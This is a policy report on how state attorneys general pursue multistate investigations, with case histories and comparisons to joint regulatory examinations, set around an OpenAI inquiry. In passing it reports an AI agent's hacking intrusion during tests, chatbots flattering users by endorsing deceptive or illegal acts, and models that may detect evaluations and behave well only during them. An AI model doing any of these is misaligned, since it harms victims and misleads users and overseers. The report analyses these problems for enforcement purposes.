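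The list is well targeted, and the states could draw it up from news reports and the companies' own statements. Reading the answers would be much harder. The same letter cites more than 17,000 actions the agent took during the intrusion and a report that OpenAI's employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from their tests. A demand for "all materials" could bring the states as much data, with fewer people to read it.

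The 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were safe to run. The intrusion showed that such tests are risky, but developers also use them to learn whether their next model is dangerous. An office with a technologist might have asked for specific containment measures instead.

Alabama signed the letter and three weeks later issued its own subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Joining the group did not prevent the state from acting alone, and a company cannot assume that an agreement with a lead state will bind the others.

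The two groups also seem to divide along party lines. All 15 signatories of the August letter are Republicans, while the attorneys general of New York and Colorado are Democrats. The June coalition's full membership is unknown, however, so it may include Republicans too. If the groups do not share evidence, OpenAI will answer overlapping questions twice and each group will need its own experts. The simplest remedy would be for one state from each group to agree on how to exchange documents, even if the groups never merge.

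### Agreements that stop limitation periods

A limitation period is the time within which a party must sue. It differs by state and by claim, and it can expire during a slow investigation. A coalition therefore often asks the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the period for an agreed time while the investigation continues.

Suppose a state has three years to sue over something a company did in June 2024, so its time would run out in June 2027. In December 2026 the company signs an agreement that the next year will not count toward that limit. When the agreement ends in December 2027, the state still has its remaining six months and can sue until June 2028.

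The company can refuse to sign a tolling agreement, but the states may then sue at once to protect their claims, before the two sides have had a chance to settle. Most companies would rather wait. Each state must check that the agreement names it, covers every statute it might use and starts before its own limitations period expires, because an agreement signed too late may not revive the claim. States that join the coalition later need to be added, which is easy to overlook when a lead state handles the paperwork for dozens of others.

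A tolling agreement pauses the deadline for filing suit but does not preserve evidence. A developer may retire a model within a year or two, and without its weights, settings and test environment nobody can reproduce the behaviour in dispute. States should therefore ask the company at the start to keep a working copy of each relevant model for as long as the agreement lasts, since a document-retention notice may not clearly cover a running system.

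### Paying for shared experts

A coalition can borrow a technologist from a member, hire an outside expert or seek a grant. If it hires someone, a lead state usually signs the contract and the others contribute. The members have to agree who directs the expert, who owns the results and whether a state that leaves may still use them. They also need to check the expert's ties to the company. It is often wise to have one expert advise the investigators and another testify, because the other side can usually question a witness about the basis of an opinion.

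NAAG administers money from past settlements for this kind of expense. One of its funds pays for investigating and prosecuting breaches of state consumer protection laws, and a committee of attorneys general awards the grants, according to NAAG. Successful cases can replenish the grant money. When states settled with the consulting firm McKinsey over opioids, $7 million went to replace grants that attorneys general had spent on opioid investigations, and about $215,000 reimbursed states for the cost of investigating the firm, NAAG reports. An AI case that ended only in safer testing practices would not replenish the grant money.

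The Center for State Enforcement of Antitrust and Consumer Protection Laws (the State Center) offers smaller grants. According to NAAG's *How the State Center Supports the Antitrust and Consumer Protection Efforts*, it once paid for document-search software when most states had none. It also offers enforcement offices up to 20 free hours with computer scientists, on subjects including machine learning, according to the grant directory Kindora. Those hours would be enough to improve a draft subpoena. But the specialists Stein and colleagues surveyed thought that judging another party's evidence about one model would take at least three people working for a month, or about 480 hours, of which the free consultation would cover 4 per cent.

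Some states instead hire private law firms for a share of the winnings. This brings in staff and money without an appropriation, but these firms gain more from a large payment than from changes in a company's conduct. Crowell & Moring's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* reports that attorneys general at a 2024 conference named this as an obstacle to fair settlements. It is a serious drawback for advanced AI, where changing the company's conduct may be the main goal.

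### Negotiation and settlement in each state

Once staff have reviewed the evidence, the two sides test each other's arguments in meetings and written papers. The executive committee negotiates, but each attorney general decides whether to accept. Companies sometimes bypass staff and appeal to an attorney general, so the officials at the 2024 conference urged their colleagues to keep up with what their staff were doing. They also said that executive committees should tell companies more clearly what they were looking for and why.

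A settlement can take several forms. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises the attorney general that it will change its conduct, usually without admitting a breach. A consent decree is a court order that both sides agree to, and a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt. Either can require regular reports or an outside monitor. Companies tend to resist monitors and to ask for a chance to correct any breach before a state can act on it.

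A coalition has no legal existence of its own, so each state signs a settlement separately and, where a court is involved, files in its own courts under its own statutes. The terms are usually the same or nearly so. Separate filing preserves each state's independence and lets any of them enforce the terms later. States can also decline to settle, as Alabama, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia did when others settled opioid claims with Johnson & Johnson in 2021 (NAAG's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements*). Because a company may therefore still face lawsuits after settling, it may offer less or insist that a minimum number of states sign.

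Dividing the money causes disputes. The officials at the 2024 conference complained that executive committees sometimes chose a formula that treated other members unfairly. Committee states can reply that they did the work, and some extra payment for it is reasonable. Members would have less to argue about if they agreed on the formula before they knew how much money there would be.

States concluded about 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year in the period covered by NAAG's history of the practice. An AI settlement would be harder because terms that name a particular model would soon be out of date. The states would need to regulate the developer's process instead, for example by requiring certain tests before every release. They would also need to keep someone who can judge whether the tests are adequate, because experts hired for the case will probably have left by the time later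 models are released.

### What NAAG and the Attorney General Alliance supply

NAAG grew out of a 1907 meeting on how states could cooperate against Standard Oil, and now has 56 members from the states, territories and District of Columbia. Toth (2018), then its executive director, writes in *The National Association of Attorneys General* that it often acts as a central point of contact in coalitions. NAAG does not choose targets, direct investigations or join lawsuits. Its training institute offered 105 courses to more than 5,000 students in 2016–17, at no charge to them or their offices.

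NAAG also helps lawyers keep up with AI. In August 2026, its newsletter on emerging technology described a Stanford study of 11 chatbots. The study found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions substantially more often than people did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal (NAAG). A lawyer working on the sycophancy part of the OpenAI subpoena could use the study to decide what to ask for. Someone with technical training would still have to test OpenAI's models and examine its data.

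NAAG endorses a policy only if at least 36 attorneys general from both parties approve it. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 did not need NAAG's endorsement to do so. NAAG's claim to be nonpartisan has become harder to defend. By late 2022, some members had withdrawn, and NAAG changed its rules so that the presidency alternates between the parties. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits against businesses, argues that NAAG has moved from coordinating cases to promoting "entrepreneurial litigation" (ATRA (2022)). NAAG denies supporting mass tort litigation. Both organizations have a stake in this dispute, but the withdrawals alone give a coalition reason to have another way to reach states outside NAAG.

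The Attorney General Alliance is a separate bipartisan nonprofit where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement. Its most relevant contribution is the AI Task Force, which brings state officials together with the companies they regulate.

### The AI Task Force and its industry partners

Attorneys General Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, announced the Task Force in November 2025, with OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. According to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025), its jobs are to identify emerging problems, develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers, particularly to protect children, and provide a standing forum in which states can coordinate their responses. The Alliance runs the Task Force, and Brown and Jackson lead it with people from the two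 companies.

Attorneys general have good reason to involve industry. The companies know how their systems work and see new kinds of misuse before the states do, while most attorneys general have nobody who could draft a technical safeguard without help. A developer can also adopt an agreed measure nationwide within weeks, without waiting for a lawsuit. States worked this way in 2019, when 51 attorneys general and 12 telephone companies agreed on principles for blocking illegal robocalls and helping to trace the callers.

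The comparison with the robocall cases has limits. The main offenders there were scammers using the telephone networks, so the phone companies and the states largely wanted the same thing. OpenAI and Microsoft make the products that the Task Force is supposed to make safer, and either could be investigated. They might favour safeguards that they already meet or that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. If a state later sued one of them, the company could argue that it had followed standards the attorneys general helped to write. The companies could also learn from regular meetings what worries enforcers. NAAG, by contrast, accepts no donations or sponsorship from corporations.

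The conflict became real seven months after the announcement, when OpenAI received the coalition's subpoena. In August 2026 Brown signed the letter accusing it of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". The partnership evidently did not stop him from criticising OpenAI in public, but we cannot tell from his signature whether the Task Force's safeguards are weaker than they would have been without the companies.

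States could keep most of the benefit by taking technical advice from developers but leaving decisions to public officials. The Task Force could publish the companies' proposals and ask independent specialists to review them. It could also state that following its safeguards gives no protection from enforcement. Members investigating a partner should keep their case staff out of its meetings and should not rely on that partner to interpret the evidence.

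## What past multistate technology cases achieved

Coalitions of state attorneys general have pursued technology companies since the 1990s, and six of their cases have enough of a public record to compare. Each case required someone to answer a technical question, such as whether a browser could be separated from an operating system or how intruders got into a database. The table shows who answered it, how long the case took and what the states achieved.

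| Case | Members | Time to result | Source of the main technical finding | What the states obtained | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, over its browser and operating system | 20 states and the District of Columbia, with the federal government | 4 years 6 months, from lawsuit to judgment | An academic hired for the trial | A court order on contracts and disclosure, with expert monitors | Yes, slowly; the effect on competition is disputed |
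| Equifax, over a data breach | 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with two federal agencies | 1 year 10 months | A forensic firm hired by Equifax | $175 million for the states; up to $425 million for consumers; a security programme | Outsiders cannot easily tell |
| Google, over location tracking | 40 states | 4 years 3 months | Journalists and university researchers | $391.5 million; clearer notices | Yes, but partly before the settlement |
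| Mercedes-Benz, over diesel emissions | A nationwide coalition led by New York | About 10 years from the Volkswagen scandal | Federal and Californian laboratories | About $150 million | Mostly through an earlier federal and Californian settlement |
| Meta, over young users | 52 attorneys general | 4 years 11 months | A whistleblower's documents | $12 billion guaranteed, about $5 billion conditional; product changes; an auditor | Too early to tell |
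| Character.AI, over the sale of users' chats | 42 attorneys general | 7 weeks, with the sale not yet final | Consumer groups' tests and company records | Children's accounts left out of the sale | In part |

Equifax settled quickly, and a bankruptcy court determined the timing of the Character.AI case. The other four cases took more than four years each. Cases outside technology can also be slow. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) reports that the $7.4 billion opioid settlement 55 attorneys general signed with Purdue Pharma and its owners resolved a six-year lawsuit. But AI developers replace their models within months, so a coalition that took four years to settle a case would probably be settling over a model that nobody still used.

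### Microsoft and its Technical Committee

In May 1998 the federal government, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft for unlawfully protecting its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Microsoft had built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, and argued that removing it would damage the rest of Windows. The federal government hired Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, who wrote a program with two assistants that removed access to the browser from Windows 98. Microsoft played a video in court that appeared to show Felten's program slowing the computer down. The government's lawyers noticed inconsistencies between shots, and Microsoft's witness conceded that the video did not show one continuous test on one machine.

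Three people could do this work because Windows was sold in shops and ran on an ordinary computer. An outside expert would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to do similar work on an unreleased AI model.

An appeals court upheld the core of the case against Microsoft in 2001 but threw out an order to break the company in two. The coalition then split. New York and eight other states accepted a settlement the federal government had negotiated, while California, eight more states and the District of Columbia held out for tougher terms. In November 2002, after a separate trial on remedies, the judge gave the holdouts much the same terms as the settlement. Only Massachusetts appealed, and it lost in 2004.

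The Microsoft settlement created a Technical Committee of three experts in software design. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could hire its own engineers, interview Microsoft's employees, read Windows source code and take complaints from rivals.

Much of the committee's work concerned protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers. Microsoft had to license these to competitors, and a licence was useless unless the accompanying documents were accurate. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to write working software from them alone, and logged the errors and gaps. California's group of states had its own technical expert, Craig Hunt, who worked alongside the engineers.

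The engineers found so many faults in the documentation that Microsoft had to rewrite much of it, and a decree due to end in November 2007 lasted until May 2011. Microsoft agreed to extend the terms on protocols. In January 2008, the judge extended most of the others at the states' request, although the federal Justice Department opposed this. Those other terms would have lapsed if the states had not been parties in their own right.

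Nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. That probably made Microsoft more willing to open its source code, but a state that wanted to enforce the decree needed another expert to establish the same facts. States negotiating with an AI developer should ask for the right to use a monitor's test results in court or, failing that, to have their own expert attend the tests.

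Microsoft dropped restrictive contracts with computer makers and published thousands of pages of technical documents. Economists still disagree about how much these changes helped competitors, since Internet Explorer kept most of the browser market for years after the judgment.

### Google's location settings

Android phones had a setting called Location History, and Google told users on its help page that with it off, "the places you go are no longer stored". In 2018 K. Shankari, a researcher at Berkeley, had turned the setting off, but her phone still asked her to rate a shop she had just visited. The Associated Press investigated with computer scientists at Princeton and found that Google kept storing the time and place whenever someone used certain apps, because a second setting, Web & App Activity, also saved locations and was on by default. The AP published the story that August, and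 Google rewrote the help page within days.

Forty states, led by Oregon and Nebraska, investigated Google and settled with it in November 2022. Google paid $391.5 million and agreed to tell users more when they switched a location setting on or off and to explain on a single page what data it collected.

Journalists and academics had answered the technical question before the states began, but the states could add the power to compel documents. Arizona, which investigated alone, obtained emails in which Google employees complained that the settings were confusing. Those emails mattered because a company that knows its customers are misled has a much weaker defence than one that has merely written a poor help page.

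Google corrected its most misleading statement four years before it paid the settlement. In December 2023, it announced that it would keep users' location timelines on their phones instead of its own servers, which went further than the settlement required. Legal pressure and competition with Apple over privacy may have contributed to this change.

### Equifax's data breach

In September 2017, the credit reporting company Equifax announced a breach in which intruders had taken personal data on about 147 million people. They got in through a known flaw in web software, for which a fix had been available since March. A device that should have spotted them could not inspect encrypted traffic because one of its security certificates had expired.

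Equifax had hired Mandiant, a forensic firm, to trace the intrusion, and congressional investigators later published a detailed history of it. The states could therefore focus on whether Equifax's security met legal requirements. This helps explain why they settled by July 2019, sooner than in any other settled case.

The states' settlement with Equifax over its data breach gave them $175 million and required the company to run a stronger security programme, with regular outside assessments. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the settlement made another breach less likely, because a company can avoid a breach through luck as well as good security.

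A harmful incident involving AI might leave similar evidence, such as server logs of an agent's actions. The states could then rely partly on forensic work by the developer or the victim. But an AI developer may dispute whether its model caused the harm, while Equifax could not plausibly deny that data had left its systems. The developer's own experts will also have written the first account of what happened.

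### Meta and young users

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a series based on internal Meta documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. The documents included research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Eight states then led an investigation, according to the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In October 2023 dozens of states sued together in federal court, and nine other attorneys general sued in their own states. They alleged that Meta had designed its products to keep children using them, lied about the dangers and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

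In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' claims without a trial, finding factual disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in August, with 25 other states expected to follow. By then Meta had lost two other cases that year over harm to young people (Ortutay's *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (2026)). In one of them, a jury awarded New Mexico $375 million in March. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the Oakland jury that Meta had consistently put profit before safety.

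Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed payments at $12 billion, about 6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Roughly $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable obligations. This condition gives Meta a reason to welcome enforcement against its rivals, and Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to join in its announcement of the settlement (Meta (2026)).

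Meta must limit teenagers' use at night and their total time each day, and hide like counts by default. Within a year, it must also distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults to a stated standard of accuracy. A lawyer can check whether a like count is visible, but testing an age estimator requires a sample of users whose ages the tester knows and someone who can work out how often the system errs and for whom.

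An independent auditor will do the checking. Meta must agree on the choice of auditor with a State Committee of no more than six attorney general offices, drawn from both parties. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns straight to the committee. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not otherwise bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Researchers would then have no chance to spot errors in the auditor's methods.

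The privacy group EPIC says the settlement's audits last five years, while JURIST reports that most of Meta's obligations last ten. The states will need another way to check Meta's compliance for the remaining five years. EPIC also argues that many of the terms only require Meta to provide what it already claimed to offer. That is a fair criticism of the settlement's ambition, but an enforceable promise is more useful to a state than a voluntary one, especially where the voluntary one did not work.

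### Character.AI and the sale of users' chats

Character.AI let users talk with AI characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began selling its assets. Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court of their concerns, with help from a bankruptcy lawyer at NAAG (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The states thus already share one kind of specialist, so some 40 offices did not each have to find a bankruptcy lawyer within two days.

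The first results were poor. On 30 October the judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules of the sale. The company then drafted a contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions the states had set for protecting users and their data, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

On 20 November a larger group of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million held by minors. The company's privacy policy had said it did not sell personal information for money, and the states argued that nothing in the contract limited what the buyer could do with the chats (Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised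 users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The judge let the bidder go forward on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and the company named an investment firm, Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

On 2 December, the company announced that the same bidder had won the auction and would not receive any accounts or data belonging to under-18s (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The company did not mention the states in its statement, and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman had also been involved, but the 42 objections very likely contributed to this exclusion. Adults' chats will still move to the new owner. State officials were still pressing their case ahead of hearings on 7 and 8 December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app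 and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

Character.AI's models are also part of the sale. The states asked the court to exclude any model trained on sensitive data, citing earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. Someone with technical training would need to read those records, then test whether the models can reproduce private conversations, but the seven weeks between bankruptcy and auction leave almost no time to recruit that person.

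The states' first filing, the notice of 14 October, reused earlier work. It cited chatbot tests by two consumer organisations, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. Its figures for the number of accounts came from company records cited in a lawsuit that Kentucky had brought on its own. One state's investigation can therefore help 40 others long after it begins, if the first state is allowed to share its findings or has already published them.

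### Whether a coalition gets more than a state acting alone

Texas stayed out of the Google coalition and sued the company separately in 2022. It settled in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, three and a half times what the 40 states had received in total, a comparison the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, made when he announced the deal. Four other states and the District of Columbia also settled location claims on their own. Dividing each settlement by 2020 census population gives a rough comparison of the results.

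| Settling with Google | Date | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 40 states | November 2022 | $391.5 million | $1.67 |
| California | September 2023 | $93 million | $2.35 |
| Indiana | December 2022 | $20 million | $2.95 |
| Washington | May 2023 | $39.9 million | $5.18 |
| Arizona | October 2022 | $85 million | $11.89 |
| District of Columbia | December 2022 | $9.5 million | $13.78 |
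| Texas | May 2025 | $1.375 billion | $47.18 |

Every government that acted alone got more per resident than the coalition did. Texas's figure is the least comparable, because its settlement resolved claims about private browsing and biometric data, such as face and voice prints, as well as location. Texas has a biometric identifier statute that allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and most members of the coalition had no similar law. Texas also used that statute, along with one other, to obtain $1.4 billion from Meta in July 2024 (VCPost's *Meta Agrees to $1.4 Billion Settlement With Texas Over Facebook Images* (2024)).

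Nobody has published how Texas's settlement divides among the location, biometric and browsing claims. If Texas had settled the location claims at Arizona's rate per resident, they would have brought in about $347 million, leaving about $1 billion for the other two. On that assumption, the biometric and browsing claims account for most of the gap between Texas and the coalition. But Arizona, whose case was only about location, got seven times as much per resident as the coalition.

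The Equifax settlements show a similar gap. Indiana and Massachusetts stayed out of the coalition and settled separately in 2020 for $19.5 million and $18.2 million, or $2.87 and $2.59 per resident. The coalition's $175 million comes to about 55 cents per resident. Residents of both states could still claim from the consumer fund in the national settlement, so their governments received more per resident without giving up what the other states had negotiated.

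One explanation is that a company pays to avoid lawsuits, and many members of a large coalition would never have sued. Suppose Google expected a determined state to cost it $12 per resident, and thought states with a seventh of the coalition's population would sue if talks failed. It would then offer the coalition about $1.70 per resident. These figures match the settlements, but that doesn't prove Google reasoned this way. States that sue alone also probably have the best evidence, the strongest statutes or the most money for litigation, so an average coalition member could not count on doing as well as Arizona.

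In the Meta settlement, by contrast, the coalition got more per resident than Texas, which settled separately on the same day. The coalition includes four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Calvert (2026), *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*), with roughly 300 million residents, so the guaranteed $12 billion is worth about $40 per resident. Texas settled for just over $1 billion (The Texas Tribune (2026)), or about $34 per resident. Unlike the 40 states that settled with Google, this coalition had sued, survived an attempt to end the case early and put witnesses before a jury. That pressure may have helped Texas too, since Meta had good reason to settle everything at once.

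Even so, the coalition did not do better than every state that acted alone. New Mexico's verdict is worth $177 per resident, if it survives Meta's appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the multistate settlement the weaker result (Fortune, 2026).

Coalitions get money for states that would otherwise have received none. The 40 states in the Google case received almost $10 million each on average, and most had no lawsuit of their own under way. The figures do not support the claim that pooling gets more money per resident, and a state with strong evidence and the means to go to trial may do better alone. A coalition that wants to keep such a state will have to offer it a larger share or show that the coalition is prepared to sue.

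Money is the easiest result to compare, but it may not be the most important one for advanced AI. Google said its settlement with Texas required no new changes to its products, whereas the 40 states at least obtained clearer notices. A coalition that wants a developer to test its models properly can reasonably accept less money in return for good terms and someone able to check that the developer follows them.

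### Where the technical findings came from

None of the six cases relied on an attorney general's own staff for the decisive technical finding. An academic hired by the federal government supplied it in the Microsoft case, and a forensic firm supplied it in the Equifax case. Journalists and researchers exposed Google's tracking, a whistleblower exposed Meta's research, and consumer groups tested Character.AI's chatbots. Six prominent cases are a small sample, and staff may have done technical work that never became public. But the pattern fits what is known about staffing, since most of these offices employed no technologist when the cases began.

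State employees were decisive in one case, the Volkswagen emissions case, though they worked for an environmental regulator. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads with measuring equipment and found that the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They published the results in May 2014. The California Air Resources Board, which had its own laboratory, repeated the tests and spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

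Federal and Californian laboratories then tested other manufacturers' diesels and found undisclosed software in Mercedes-Benz vehicles. The company settled with the federal government and California in 2020. New York led a coalition of all the states to a further settlement in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026). The attorneys general could rely on measurements that others had already made and that the company was unlikely to explain away.

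Advanced AI has more in common with the emissions cases than with the privacy settlements. Most privacy cases compare what a company said with what it did, which emails, logs and contracts can show. The claims against Equifax and Meta were largely of this kind, and so was the Google case, although it began with a simple test that anyone with an Android phone could repeat. A claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, or will not deceive its supervisors, concerns what the model can do under conditions that may never have arisen. The company may never have tested the claim, in which case there are no results for investigators to obtain or a whistleblower to leak. Advanced models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested, so, as with Volkswagen's cars, good behaviour in an official test may not be good evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

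Felten, the university researchers in West Virginia and the Californian laboratory also had the advantage of being able to buy the product. If a developer uses a model only internally, the states would have nothing to buy and probably no journalist's findings to start from.

Attorneys general can still contribute a great deal without a laboratory. They used legal compulsion, which journalists and academics lack, to obtain the Google emails and the Character.AI account records. They can also turn a finding into an enforceable order. These six coalitions succeeded mainly by adding legal force to facts that other people had uncovered. A coalition that has to uncover facts about an AI system on its own would be attempting something none of them did.

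### The cases that leave no record

These cases are a biased sample because coalitions publicise their successes. An attorney general who drops an inquiry has little to gain by announcing it, and the company would usually rather keep it quiet too.

The public learns about failed multistate cases mainly when they reach court. In December 2020, a coalition of 48 attorneys general sued Facebook (now Meta) over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge dismissed the case the following June because the states had waited too long, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. If the attorneys general had noticed this problem earlier and ended the investigation without suing, the public would probably know only that there had been an investigation.

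NAAG once reported 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year, but without a count of abandoned inquiries, nobody can calculate how often coalitions succeed. Thirty settlements would be a 75 percent success rate if states had opened 40 inquiries, but only 25 percent if they had opened 120. A state deciding whether to lend staff to a coalition would want to know the actual rate.

The bias also affects what the record suggests about expertise. If coalitions often abandoned technical cases because nobody could interpret the evidence, the surviving cases would be those in which a journalist, an academic or a whistleblower had already interpreted it. Anyone reading those cases might conclude that states can manage without experts, even though a shortage of experts was the main reason the other cases failed.

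States could correct this with little effort. Each year, NAAG or the lead states could publish the number of multistate inquiries opened and closed, with a broad reason for each closure, such as weak evidence, an expired deadline or a lack of technical staff. They would not have to name the companies.

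## Joint examinations by tax, banking and insurance regulators

Tax, banking and insurance regulators have standing power to examine companies, so unlike most attorneys general, they can audit companies regularly as well as investigate them. Many of the companies they oversee operate nationwide, and the regulators have worked out ways to examine a company once and let many states use the result.

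| | Joint tax audit | Single payments examination | Coordinated insurance examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the company | States nominate companies, and each state decides whether to join | A task force of state regulators | The insurer's home state for finances; usually a group of states for nationwide problems with customers |
| Who supplies examiners | The Multistate Tax Commission, from its own staff | Several states, under a lead state | The home or lead state, often with contractors |
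| Who pays | The states | Mostly the company, through fees | Mostly the insurer |
| How states share findings | Each participating state gets a report and working papers | States that license the company share one report | Other states rely on the home state's report and exchange files in confidence |
| Who may penalise | Each state | Each state, often through a joint settlement | Each state |

### Tax audits by the Multistate Tax Commission

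The Multistate Tax Commission, an agency that states created by compact in 1967, employs auditors who check companies' sales and income taxes for many states at once. The compact lets the Commission propose an audit itself and make it conditional on enough states signing up. It can also turn down a request when it lacks the staff.

The auditors gather the facts once and then apply each state's law to them. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit and has 10 per cent of its sales, 4 per cent of its property and 4 per cent of its payroll in each of two states. One state taxes profit based on sales alone, so it can tax $10 million. The other averages the three percentages, so it can tax $6 million. Both states use the same figures, much as states with different consumer protection statutes could use the same finding about an AI model.

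The Commission then sends each state its recommended changes to the company's tax, but it cannot impose any tax itself. Each state decides whether to accept the recommendation, sends its own bill and adds any penalty. The company can appeal separately in each state.

States pay the Commission what the audits cost, which is easy to justify because an audit that finds unpaid tax brings in money. An AI examination often would not bring in money, so a pool would need funding that does not depend on what it finds. The compact also allows audit information to be used only for tax purposes, which would ordinarily keep it out of an attorney general's consumer protection case. States that want an AI examination to support later lawsuits should provide for that when they set up the scheme.

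### One examination for nationwide payments firms

A company that moves money for the public, such as a payment app, needs a licence from almost every state, and each of those states may examine it. In 2020 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' association, announced a single examination for payments firms operating in at least 40 states. At launch, the programme covered 78 firms that together moved more than $1 trillion a year.

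One state leads each examination, and others lend examiners with particular skills, such as cybersecurity or the prevention of money laundering. The examiners read the firm's policies and check samples of its transactions to see whether its software flagged suspicious payments as the policies require.

In January 2025, Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, agreed to pay 48 state regulators $80 million. The regulators had found that it did not meet some anti-money-laundering rules, which require firms to verify customers' identities, report suspicious activity and control high-risk accounts. Seven states led the enforcement. Block also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, report to the states within nine months and correct any deficiencies over the following year.

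The $80 million averages about $1.7 million per agency. Three months later, New York's Department of Financial Services settled separately with Block for $40 million, half of what the 48 agencies received together. New York's case also covered Block's bitcoin business, so the two amounts are not strictly comparable, but the gap resembles the one in the Google location cases, where states that acted alone got more per resident than the coalition.

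### How insurance regulators divide the work

Insurance regulators rely mainly on a company's home state, which examines the insurer's finances, usually at least once every five years. The other states where the insurer does business generally accept the home state's report because the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' own association, accredits state insurance departments. The agenda for the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) includes a private session on whether individual departments meet its financial regulation standards.

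Market conduct examinations, which review how an insurer treats its customers, are harder to leave to one state because practices and laws vary. A working group of regulators coordinates those that involve several states. It meets in private when it discusses specific companies and joint examinations, according to the agenda for the NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). The NAIC supplies handbooks, training and staff support, but it cannot fine an insurer or withdraw its licence.

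Any pool for AI would need something like accreditation. A state that acts on another state's examination must trust the examiners' competence, and a state without a technologist cannot judge that competence itself.

### The NAIC's AI pilot

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 on how insurers should govern their use of AI. In summer 2025, one of its working groups proposed a set of questionnaires, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help regulators find out what insurers were actually doing. The group later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). States can choose whether to use the supplement, which is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

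Twelve states tried the questionnaires on insurers from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The March minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) record that each state chose from its own domestic insurers. Most chose one to 10, and two wrote to more than 10. If each of the other 10 states contacted at least one, the pilot reached at least 32 insurers. When an insurer belonged to a larger group, regulators also alerted states outside the pilot.

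Some states added the questionnaires to a financial or market conduct examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate inquiry. Any state could change the questions. This flexibility probably made it easier to recruit 12 states, but it makes their results harder to compare.

### What the four exhibits ask

The supplement has four exhibits. Version 5.0, which incorporates lessons from the pilot, appears in full in the 31 August meeting papers, also titled NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

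In Exhibit A, the insurer states how many AI systems it uses in each of 12 listed areas, including marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection, and in any other area. It then counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances. For both, it must separate generative and agentic models (the latter carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one) from generalised linear models, a statistical method insurers have long used to set prices. A regulator who finds little of importance in Exhibit A can stop there.

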